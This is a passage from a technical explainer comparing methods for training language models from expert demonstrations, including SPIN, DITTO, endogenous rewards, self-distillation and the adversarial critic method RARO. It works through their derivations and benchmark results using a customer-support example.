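Their first experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the 6.9-billion-parameter demonstrator 24% of the time after SFT, and 33% after several rounds of IRL. The reward model also became more accurate at predicting human preference labels that weren't used in training. But the demonstrator had been trained with RLHF, so human preferences had already shaped all 10,000 demonstrations, and a company whose demonstrations come from its own staff can't assume it would get the same result.

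The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraChat, a set of dialogues. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the policy's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so guessing would get 50%.

| RewardBench category | Starting model | Round one | Round two |
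|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |

The average rose from 55.9% to 69.8% even though accuracy on safety fell to chance. Safety accuracy may have fallen because UltraChat consists mostly of helpful conversations, so its contrasts contain little information about when to refuse a request. The support company's reward would be similarly unreliable in any situation its staff's replies don't cover.

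### Self-play fine-tuning

A second network takes extra memory, so Li and colleagues also give an implicit version of their algorithm, IRFT. It replaces the reward with the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so only the policy needs to be trained. The exact likelihood gradient for this reward is the same as SFT's, but IRFT's updates differ because it passes the difference between the log-ratios of the demonstrated and sampled replies through a logistic loss, and reuses each batch of sampled replies while the policy changes.

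SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, uses the same loss. They derived it as a game between a player that generates replies and a player that tells them apart from the demonstrations. At iteration $t$ the current model $\pi_t$ writes a reply $y'$ to every prompt, and training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

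This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the explicit procedure, with a log-ratio in place of the reward network. The new policy becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, and the process repeats. Li and colleagues show that IRFT with a single round of sampling is the same as SPIN's first iteration.

When an iteration starts, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so both log-ratios are zero for every pair. The gradient terms from the sampled replies average to zero, which leaves an expected gradient equal to SFT's multiplied by $\beta/2$. SPIN's expected gradient departs from SFT's direction only as the policy changes within the iteration. If $\pi_t$ already matches the staff, demonstrations and samples have the same distribution, and the expected gradient is zero.

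*FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies SPIN to spreadsheet formulas, shows the signal weakening well before that. The model's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four iterations and then stayed at about 69%. During training, the share of its formulas that exactly matched the expert's rose from 71.4% to 76.1%, and the share that gave the correct result when run, whether or not they matched, rose from 83.9% to 88.3%.

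Pairs of identical formulas contribute nothing to the gradient. By the end, about 12% of pairs had two different formulas with the same result, and another 12% had a right formula and a wrong one. So in about half of the pairs that still differed, the loss penalised a correct formula for how it was written. The same could happen at the support desk once the policy's fixes are mostly right.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes instability in SPIN to the shrinking advantage of demonstrations over current samples. Its method, T-SPIN, maintains some contrast by adding a term based on earlier output. This term has a weight of 0.1 after the first iteration.

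Li and colleagues' convergence theorem makes a different case for sampling more often. It bounds the smallest expected squared gradient seen in training by a quantity of order $1/\sqrt{TK}+1/T$. The second term comes from outdated samples and shrinks only with more rounds, so a single round has no guarantee however long it lasts. The theorem is weaker than it may sound:

- A gradient near zero shows that training has settled, but the resulting policy may still be poor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the policy converges to.
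- The proof assumes a positive lower limit on probabilities, and the hidden constants grow as that limit shrinks. A 200-token reply with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$.
- It covers the original likelihood objective and not the logistic loss that they ran.

In experiments comparing IRFT with SPIN, sampling more often made little difference. The models were trained on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues, and their scores were averaged over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT scored 59.48 before this training, 61.02 after two SPIN iterations and 61.03 with the best IRFT setting. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia scored 37.69 with the best IRFT setting, 37.35 with SPIN and 37.27 with SFT. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they are a poor guide to how well a model writes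 replies.

SPIN can also collapse. When Zeng and colleagues used it to train their Mistral model, the model's MT-Bench score rose to 6.16 after one iteration and fell to 3.29 after the next. They attribute their own method's advantage over SPIN to its separate reward network. But the training settings may have contributed just as much to the collapse, since a second iteration improved a similar model in Li and colleagues' tests.

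Even a stable training run is designed only to match the demonstrator. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SPIN's target as a demonstration-level policy, and *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) argues that a self-play method can't do better than what it imitates. Best-of-$N$ selection with an explicit reward has no such limit in principle, but it can improve on the demonstrator only if the reward is still accurate for replies better than the demonstrator's.

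### Working from a handful of examples

Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO for very small datasets, such as seven replies from a support team's best writer. Like SPIN, it uses an implicit reward, but it gets many more comparisons from each demonstration. After a short round of SFT, the model alternates between writing several replies to each prompt and training on comparisons with DPO. DITTO ranks the demonstrations above all the model's replies, and newer replies above older ones. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current reply, 20% compare a demonstration with an older reply, and 10% compare a newer reply with an older one.

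The ranking assumes that the model improves every round, which Shaikh and colleagues usually observed but can't guarantee. They also derive a condition under which DITTO would surpass the demonstrator, but they build their pairs on the assumption that the demonstrator's average reward is the highest possible, which would make surpassing it impossible.

They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for each of 20 authors, using seven texts per author, and GPT-4 judged which method's output was closest to the author's real writing. In another study, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails as demonstrations, then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

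| | Emails and blogs | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |

The author tests aim only at recognising authorship, so DITTO should learn the same shortcut that ruins a general reward. The user study comes closer to measuring quality, but participants judged emails written on their behalf, and the quality of such emails depends largely on sounding like the sender. Neither test shows that DITTO would learn to suggest the right fix for a software problem. DITTO is better suited to teaching a model the tone of the company's best writer.

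DITTO benefited most from generating new negatives during training and keeping the reference model fixed. In a separate comparison of its variants on the emails and blogs, DITTO's win rate was 70.1%. It fell to 57.3% when all the negatives came from the start of training, and to 45.8% when the reference model changed every round, as it does in SPIN. Removing the comparisons between newer and older replies lowered the win rate by only two points. Training for more than six rounds made the results worse, probably because of overfitting.

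Training with DITTO on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT. The DITTO models also lost some general abilities, and some refused to write programs, replying that they didn't know how to code. Shaikh and colleagues had trained only a small add-on to the network, so they could restore these abilities by switching it off for unrelated requests.

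## Reading a reward from a model's own probabilities

A separate reward network's performance depends heavily on its negatives. The support company could instead calculate a reward from the probabilities of a model it already has, such as its SFT model. This requires no negatives and no reward network.

### From logits to token rewards

Wulfmeier and colleagues added a penalty to train the logits as a Q-function. One can also treat the logits of an ordinary SFT model as soft Q-values, because likelihood training already solves an IRL problem and the logits are one valid solution to it. Without discounting, the reward for writing token $a$ in state $s$ is its logit minus the value of the next state $s'$:

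$$r(s,a)=q(s,a)-v(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-v(s').$$

As before, $v(s)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and it is zero after the last token.

Suppose the model can start a two-word reply with "Restart" (logit 2) or "Reinstall" (logit 1). After "Restart", the logits are 3 for "now" and 0 for "later". After "Reinstall", both logits are 0.5.

| | "Restart" | "now" | Total | "Reinstall" | "now" | Total |
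|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 3 | | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Value of next state | 3.05 | 0 | | 1.19 | 0 | |
| Reward | −1.05 | 3 | 1.95 | −0.19 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Log-probability | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.36 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −2.01 |

"Restart" is the more probable of the two opening words, but "Reinstall" has the higher reward. The complete replies differ by 1.64 in both total reward and log-probability. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so a reply's total reward is its log-probability plus $v(x)$, which depends only on the question. Total reward therefore ranks replies to the same question exactly as log-probability does.

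How the reward is divided among tokens is also partly arbitrary. Adding 3 to both logits after "Restart" changes no probability, but it lowers the reward for "Restart" to −4.05 and raises the reward for "now" to 6. Normalising the probabilities cancels the added 3, so it can't make the reward unique, although *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that it does. A further rule, such as taking the smallest reward that fits, could pick out one reward, but ordinary training doesn't make the logits follow such a rule.

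Suppose the company trains its SFT model on this reward, with a KL penalty towards that same model. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, this has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term sharpening for any process that tilts a model towards the responses it is already most certain of. The main objection to rewards of this kind is that training on them sharpens the model in this sense.

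### The 2022 derivation

*Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (Hao, Liu and Mou, 2022) was the first of this group to derive such a reward. Teacher forcing is another name for the token-by-token training used in SFT. The paper proves that SFT is already a form of maximum-likelihood IRL, and the proof relies on the fact that appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result.

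Their reward subtracts the largest logit at the next position instead of the log-sum-exp, so the two replies in the example score 2 and 1. A reply loses reward whenever one of its tokens has a lower logit than the top token at that position. The highest-scoring reply is therefore the one that greedy decoding produces by always taking the most probable token. If RL fully maximized this reward, it would only teach the policy to write what the SFT model writes under greedy decoding.

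Hao and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base on 60,000 dialogue pairs, then ran RL on a million lines from film subtitles without using the replies. BLEU-2 rose from 8.96 to 11.02. Self-training, in which the model learns from its own replies, reached 9.10, and RL on a learned prediction of BLEU reached 10.34. On paraphrasing, the gain was much smaller, from 23.27 to 23.78 on a score that also penalises copying the input.

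The comparison with self-training is some evidence against the objection, since both methods reinforce what the SFT model already prefers. But BLEU is a crude measure of dialogue, and better optimisation could also explain the difference. When Hao and colleagues gave the same total reward at the end of each reply, BLEU-2 reached only 9.75. Dividing a reward among tokens can therefore help training even though it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The policy ended up writing meaningless sentences when it trained on samples from its latest version, so Hao and colleagues updated the version used for sampling only once every 5,000 steps.

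### The claim of a generalist reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to any model trained on next-token prediction, including one that has only been pretrained. They use the log-sum-exp version and call it the endogenous reward.

Their first theorem bounds the error in using the model's log-probabilities to compare two replies. If the expert's behaviour is optimal for some true reward plus an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, the difference in true reward between two replies is $\alpha$ times the difference in the expert's log-probabilities. If the model's log-probability for every token is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the reward difference computed from the model for two replies of $H$ tokens is off by at most $2\alpha H\epsilon$. The logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model has a slope of at most $1/4$, so the predicted preference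 probability is off by at most $\alpha H\epsilon/2$.

With $\alpha=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and 200 tokens, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The assumption is a bigger problem, because it defines the better reply as the one the expert is more likely to write. That is tolerable when the expert is the company's best staff, but much less so when it is the web text used in pretraining, where a common error can be more probable than a rare correct answer.

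The second theorem bounds how far each policy falls short of the expert, by order $H^2\epsilon$ for the original model and $H\epsilon$ after RL on the endogenous reward. Li, Xu and colleagues take this as proof that RL corrects compounding errors. However, they assume that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, then compare policies on reward alone. Suppose the staff offer a refund in 60% of billing complaints and an explanation in 40%. If we leave out the part of the reward that depends only on the question, the staff's average reward is $0.6\log0.6+0.4\log0.4$, or −0.67. A policy that always offers a refund gets $\log0.6$, or −0.51, and so outscores the staff it is meant to imitate. Sharpening therefore counts as an improvement under this comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues also show that repeating the process brings no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for its own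 reward.

They tested the reward on RM-Bench, which asks a reward model to pick the better of two responses.

| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Best trained reward model | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
| Best prompted judge | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |

The endogenous reward and the prompted judge both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on preferences. The result therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction alone would have been enough.

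The tested reward also differs from the one in the theorems. It multiplies each token's reward by a weight that shrinks by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03. In a 200-token response, the first 49 tokens carry about three-quarters of the total weight. Some change like this was probably necessary, because a plain sum of log-probabilities favours short replies, as negative rewards do in GAIL. But with these weights the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the ranking depends on the overall level of the logits, which likelihood training does not determine. Li, Xu and colleagues used different weights on their other benchmarks, which makes the 0.1-point lead over the trained model even less meaningful.

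They then used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own reward, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. In this run, the weight shrank by 5% per token with no lower limit. The 200th token had a weight of about 0.00004, so the final answer of a solution that long had almost no direct effect on its reward. In their printed example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a clear solution. RL may have taught it mainly to stay on task. A control run with an uninformative reward would have tested this, but they don't report one.

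Instructions in the prompt affect the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model a different prompt for each of four domains, including business and entertainment, and each prompt produced the most accurate rewards in its own domain. The support company could therefore describe its standards in the prompt, though the model must already be able to apply them.

### Log-ratio rewards

DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to a text. A stock phrase to which both assign the same probability gets a reward of zero, however probable it is. The log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, so each token has its own reward. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues inserted a false job title and salary into a text and scored it with a DPO-trained Pythia model. The rewards of the incorrect tokens stood out, but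 this was a single example chosen to illustrate the point. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports limited overlap between the tokens with the largest rewards early in DPO training and those with the largest rewards at the end, so token rewards also depend on when training stops.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT learns the same kind of reward from demonstrations. They start from matching the expert's distribution under a KL penalty, turn this into a search over rewards, and substitute in the optimal policy for each reward. If they measure the mismatch by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the objective becomes the log-ratio on the demonstrations. Because the reference model is fixed, maximising this log-ratio is the same as SFT.

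The total variation step is valid only if the reward stays between −½ and ½, a bound the derivation omits. Without the bound, the objective is the usual IRL likelihood. The link to SFT therefore holds, but SFT minimises forward KL, not total variation.

Wang and colleagues infer that SFT doesn't restrain how far the policy moves, so they lower the SFT learning rate. With the lower rate, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 17.3% to 19.4%. This is useful for a company that plans to run both stages, but a smaller learning rate could help for reasons unrelated to rewards.

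They also tested whether the log-sum-exp of the logits behaves like a value. They scored the steps of mathematical solutions with several models, which ranked the steps similarly. The rankings were almost identical for four copies of one base model that had trained on different parts of the same dataset. Models can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they started from the same network. A direct test would check whether solutions more often reach the right answer from steps with high values.

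Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper left open how well its implicit reward would generalise compared with an explicit one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same data, loss and starting model. The implicit rewards generalised worse, especially to unfamiliar data, because they relied more on superficial features of the tokens. Such a reward would probably score a company's standard replies less accurately after they were reworded.

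### Putting the demonstration in the prompt

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher's prompt also includes the expert's answer and an instruction to write its own answer. The student writes a response, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. In most experiments, the teacher's parameters were a running average of the student's.

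Shenfeld and colleagues present this as distillation, and contrast it with methods that infer an explicit reward. They also give an IRL interpretation, in which the student maximises

$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x),$$

where $c$ is the demonstration and $\pi_k$ the current student. The interpretation depends on the assumption that a model with the demonstration in its prompt behaves like the optimal next policy. It also requires reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice, so the interpretation describes the method only approximately.

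To check the assumption, they used a task in which the model must choose the right software tool and call it correctly. Accuracy was 42% without demonstrations and 100% with them. The perfect score is unsurprising because the teacher had the correct call in its prompt, but all 50 reasoning traces they read were also sound. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for an SFT model, so matching the teacher required a smaller change to the original model.

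The table gives some of the results. The questions about events used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The medical test used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, with demonstrations without reasoning.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New events, every detail correct | 0% | 80% | 89% |
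| New events, indirect questions | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| Medical reasoning | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

SFT shortened the reasoning model's responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 on average, while self-distillation shortened them only to 4,180. When one model learned science questions, tool use and medicine in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with SFT. It still lost some general ability with self-distillation. Training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's responses helped less than training it on its own responses, so a good teacher doesn't account for the whole gain.

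The method needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than SFT when the model had 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also took about four times as long as SFT. Some student models copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." although their prompts included no such text. Skipping the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this.

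### Sharpening and new ability

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* argues that many models have hidden knowledge, meaning that their most probable responses tend to be better but are hard to find by sampling one token at a time. Sharpening, which trains a model with its own log-probability as the reward, can make good responses easier to produce. It can't help where the model's most probable response is wrong.

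A log-ratio reward partly answers the objection. *Beyond Imitation* runs RL on an SFT model's token rewards, measured relative to a baseline model. This favours tokens that are more likely under the SFT model than under the baseline, rather than every token with high probability under the SFT model. It still exaggerates the effects of SFT, including bad habits. Self-distillation answers the objection better, because the demonstration in the teacher's prompt contains information that the student lacks.

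Comparing accuracy at different numbers of attempts helps distinguish sharpening from new ability. Pass@$k$ is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. After complete sharpening, the model is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. Pass@1 rises from 35% to 50%, but pass@32 falls from about 98% to 50%.

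Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation's advantage over both the original model and SFT persisted up to $k=128$ in their skill tests. This is good evidence against mere sharpening. The results on questions about new events are even clearer evidence, since the original model answered none of them correctly. In both cases, the reward had access to demonstrations. Li, Xu and colleagues report only single-attempt accuracy for their mathematics models, averaged over 32 samples on two of the benchmarks, so sharpening could explain their gains. The support company can run the same test on its own bot by sampling many replies to each question and having staff check whether any contain the right fix.

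## Training a reasoning model from expert answers without a verifier

Some of the support company's tickets take an hour to diagnose, but the staff save only the final reply, not the reasoning behind it. The company wants its bot to reason before replying to these tickets, but it has only questions and expert answers to train on, and no program that can check a suggested fix.

### Why the likelihood is out of reach

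SFT needs the likelihood of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, which is, as before, a sum over every chain of thought $z$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{10{,}240}$ possible chains of 2,048 tokens. Estimating the sum from a few sampled chains works poorly when useful chains are rare. If one chain in 10,000 leads to the right diagnosis, a batch of 16 samples will almost never include one. The update then reinforces whichever useless chain made the staff's answer slightly more likely.

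Another option is to write the missing reasoning and then run ordinary SFT. Rationales written by a base model made SFT much worse on Countdown puzzles, so *TraceForge* (2026) trains a dedicated generator. It takes 10,000 conversations from the student's own model family that include real reasoning, removes the reasoning, and trains the generator to restore it. It then trains a critic to tell real traces from generated ones, and trains the generator to produce traces that the critic classifies as real. But a trace written by a model that already has the answer may justify the answer without showing how to find it.

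### Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer likely

RL can also score each sampled chain by how probable it makes the expert's answer $a^*$:

$$r(q,z)=\pi(a^*\mid q,z).$$

The average of this reward over the policy's chains is exactly $\pi(a^*\mid q)$, the likelihood that SFT would need. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses such a reward. When a question has one correct answer in one format, the objective is the same as in RL with a verifier, but the gradient is less noisy. A chain that leads to the right answer 30% of the time gets a reward of 0.3 every time, while a verifier would give it 1 or 0 depending on the answer sampled.

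This works less well for long answers. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.005. *RLPR* (2025) describes the earlier method as limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens. It uses per-token probabilities instead, which stay near 0.9 in this example.

A more serious problem is that many questions have several good answers. A chain that finds a different but equally good fix makes the staff's reply less likely, so it gets a low reward. *DARL* (2026) extends likelihood rewards to allow for diverse answers. *LeAct* (2026) trains on the probabilities that an expert system, such as a game solver, assigns to the possible actions in each state, so it can credit several good moves. The support company has no such system and usually only one reply per question.

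Cai and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that used likelihood rewards. They tried two versions of the baseline and reported the better one for each task. The first rewarded an answer with a tenth of its log-probability, with a floor of −1, so every answer less likely than about one in 22,000 got the same reward. A 100-token poem would fall below that floor even if the model gave each token a probability of 0.9. The second averaged over tokens, which avoided this problem. The baseline did fairly well on mathematics but barely improved on the untrained model at Countdown, where a puzzle can have several solutions and the dataset contains only one.

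### One model as policy and critic

Cai and colleagues' own method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), doesn't ask how likely the expert's exact words are. A critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's, without seeing the policy's chain of thought. It reasons about the two answers, then either names the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards are

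$$R_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{names expert's answer}]+\tau_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}],$$

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{names policy's answer}]+\tau_{\text{pol}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. On Countdown and mathematics, $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ was 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ was 0.6. A critic that is 52% sure which answer is the expert's expects 0.52 from guessing and 0.55 from a tie, so it does better to declare a tie. Without that option, two equally good answers would force a guess, and the policy's reward would be a matter of luck.

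A single network acts as both policy and critic under different prompts, and GRPO trains both roles in the same batch. The relative weight of the two losses controls which role improves faster. On mathematics, the critic's loss had eight times the weight of the policy's.

The likelihood argument for this kind of training applies to a critic that scores one answer at a time. Cai and colleagues used a critic that compares pairs of answers and allows ties. They don't extend the argument to that critic, so the evidence for their version is experimental.

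In the following round, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 20, 45, 10 and 23. The expert's answer is (45 − 23) + 20/10. The verdicts are invented, and a real group has 16 answers instead of four.

| Policy's answer | Value | Critic names | Critic's reward | Policy's reward | Policy's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20 + 45 × 2) − 23 | 87 | Expert's | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 45 − (23 − 20/10) | 24 | Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
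| 20/10 + 45 − 23 | 24 | Policy's | 0 | 1 | +0.6 |
| (45 − 23) + (20 − 10) | 32 | Expert's | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

RARO computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's average of 0.4, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Training makes the second and third answers, and the reasoning before them, more likely. The third gets more credit than the second only because the critic guessed wrong. Over many rounds, the tie reward should train the critic to stop guessing between equivalent answers.

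The critic trains on separate verdicts with the same scoring. Half of its pairs come from the current batch and half from a replay buffer of all earlier policy answers. The old answers help discourage the policy from returning to earlier habits. Suppose the staff use a flattering opening line in 1% of replies, an earlier policy used it in 60%, and the current policy uses it in 1%. An ideal critic trained only on current answers would give the line a reward of zero, so the policy could return to it without a penalty. If half of the policy answers in the critic's training come from the earlier policy, the line appears in 30.5% of them, and its ideal log-ratio reward is $\log(0.01/0.305)$, or −3.4.

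### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, which hadn't been trained to reason at length. They used 131,000 Countdown puzzles with expert answers from GPT-5, 103,000 mathematics problems from DeepMath, and 40,000 published poems with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. For poetry, the table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

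| | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with the model's own rationales | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Repeated DPO, expert over policy | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | none exists |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement over the starting model that training with a verifier did, but on DeepMath it achieved only 60%. This is what we would expect if the critic substitutes well for a verifier when answers are easy to check and less well when they aren't. The DeepMath proportion was similar at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the larger model didn't close the gap. Cai and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters.

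The poetry result is the closest to the support company's situation, but it has the weakest evidence. GPT-5 was the only judge, and Cai and colleagues also used its validation scores to pick each method's best poetry checkpoint. Picking checkpoints this way matters more when training is unstable, and the poetry validation score rose and fell repeatedly. The critic's reasoning in their poetry example is also nearly incoherent, although its reasoning in the mathematics examples is easy to follow. A 25% win rate against published poems is a large improvement over SFT, but human readers might not agree with GPT-5's judgments.

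On the other two tasks, the checkpoints were chosen using a verifier. A company without one would have to pay staff to grade a validation set, or accept a checkpoint that may be much worse than the best one.

Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a step of RL with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to evaluate answers before its rewards are useful.

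### What each component prevents

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. SFT scored 35.7% with this model.

| Removed | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% | Rewards stayed stable |
| Shared network | 39.4% | No distinct failure reported |
| Tie option | 38.6% | No distinct failure reported |
| Expert's answer beside the policy's | 36.9% | The policy's reward became much noisier |
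| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic declared a tie every time |
| Replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and it ended up always declaring a tie |

The standard deviation of each score is about 1.9 points, so the evidence for the shared network is weak. Removing either the critic's reasoning or the replay buffer eliminated RARO's advantage over SFT. Without replay, the policy seems to have cycled through old exploits that the critic could no longer detect, much as older text GANs did.

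Even with the full method, about 70% of verdicts were ties after 150 steps. The policy's test accuracy was 41%, so unless it was far more accurate in training, the critic must have judged many wrong answers to be as good as the expert's. Those wrong answers received the same 0.6 reward as right ones. The policy therefore learned from the minority of verdicts that were informative, which may help explain why the method still trails training with a verifier.

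### Choosing among drafts

After training, the critic can pick the best of several answers through a knockout tournament. It compares the answers in pairs, giving four verdicts per match, and the winners advance. A tournament of 16 answers takes 60 verdicts.

On DeepMath, having the critic choose from 16 drafts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Both answers in each comparison came from the policy, although in training the critic had always seen one from the expert. A critic that had learned only to recognise the expert's style would have helped little, so the gain is good evidence that it had learned something about correctness. Cai and colleagues say that the gains resemble those of a verifier-trained model under the same strategy. But their appendix shows that, in mathematics, that model's drafts were chosen using the known answers, so it got credit whenever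 any draft was right.

On poetry, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate stayed at 25.0% with the tournament. Apparently, the critic could help improve the policy's poems overall without being able to pick out the ones GPT-5 would prefer. The support company should therefore test the critic on drafts its staff have ranked before using it to choose replies for customers.

### Imitating a stronger model

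The expert can also be another language model, which makes the training a form of distillation. When the teacher is available only through a paid service, the developer sees its text but not its probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained students of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 200,000 GPT-5-Chat responses. A separate critic network gives each response a score $D$, which is the student's reward. The critic trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, with the teacher's response as the preferred one. Because these were ordinary chat responses, the experiments test adversarial training but not hidden reasoning.

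GPT-4o scored the 14-billion-parameter student at 52.1 on held-out prompts, compared with 50.6 after SFT and 51.7 for its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The student's lead over its teacher is a reason to doubt the grading. Its responses averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, so a bias toward longer responses could account for some of its score. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained students to the SFT ones in most comparisons, which makes it unlikely that grader bias explains the whole gain over SFT.

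Ye and colleagues found that the critic has to keep training. When they froze it, the student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens within about 300 steps. Both networks also needed a warm-up. Without the critic's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, no better than SFT's 49.2, while the full method scored 50.8. *SODA* (2026) proposes a partly on-policy alternative. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the adversarial critic but trains it on both earlier and new student responses, for much the same reason that RARO uses replay.

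### Judging an answer on its own

RARO's critic needs an expert answer to the same question during training, so the company can't train the policy on tickets that its staff never answered. A critic that scores one answer at a time could in principle be used on those tickets, but RARO did much worse with that kind of critic.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 human fixes to faulty programs, using a critic that was given one program at a time. With the critic's probability $D$ as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits as people do, but its fixes passed the tests no more often. When they multiplied $D$ by the test result, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. They conclude that a critic learns the style of a fix more easily than whether it works. This is the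 main risk for the support company, which has no tests to include in its reward.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., October 2026) reported a more optimistic result. In its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), a separate critic reads one answer and immediately outputs a single token, "reference" or "generated". The policy's reward is the probability of "reference". RAL therefore uses neither a paired expert answer nor reasoning by the critic, both of which seemed necessary for RARO.

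The method was tested with Qwen3 models on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a version of Countdown in which the model edits a program, and on converting SMILES strings (a text notation for molecules) into chemical formulas.

| | Multiplication | Countdown program | Chemical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| RL with a verifier | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
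| RAL, critic the size of the policy | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
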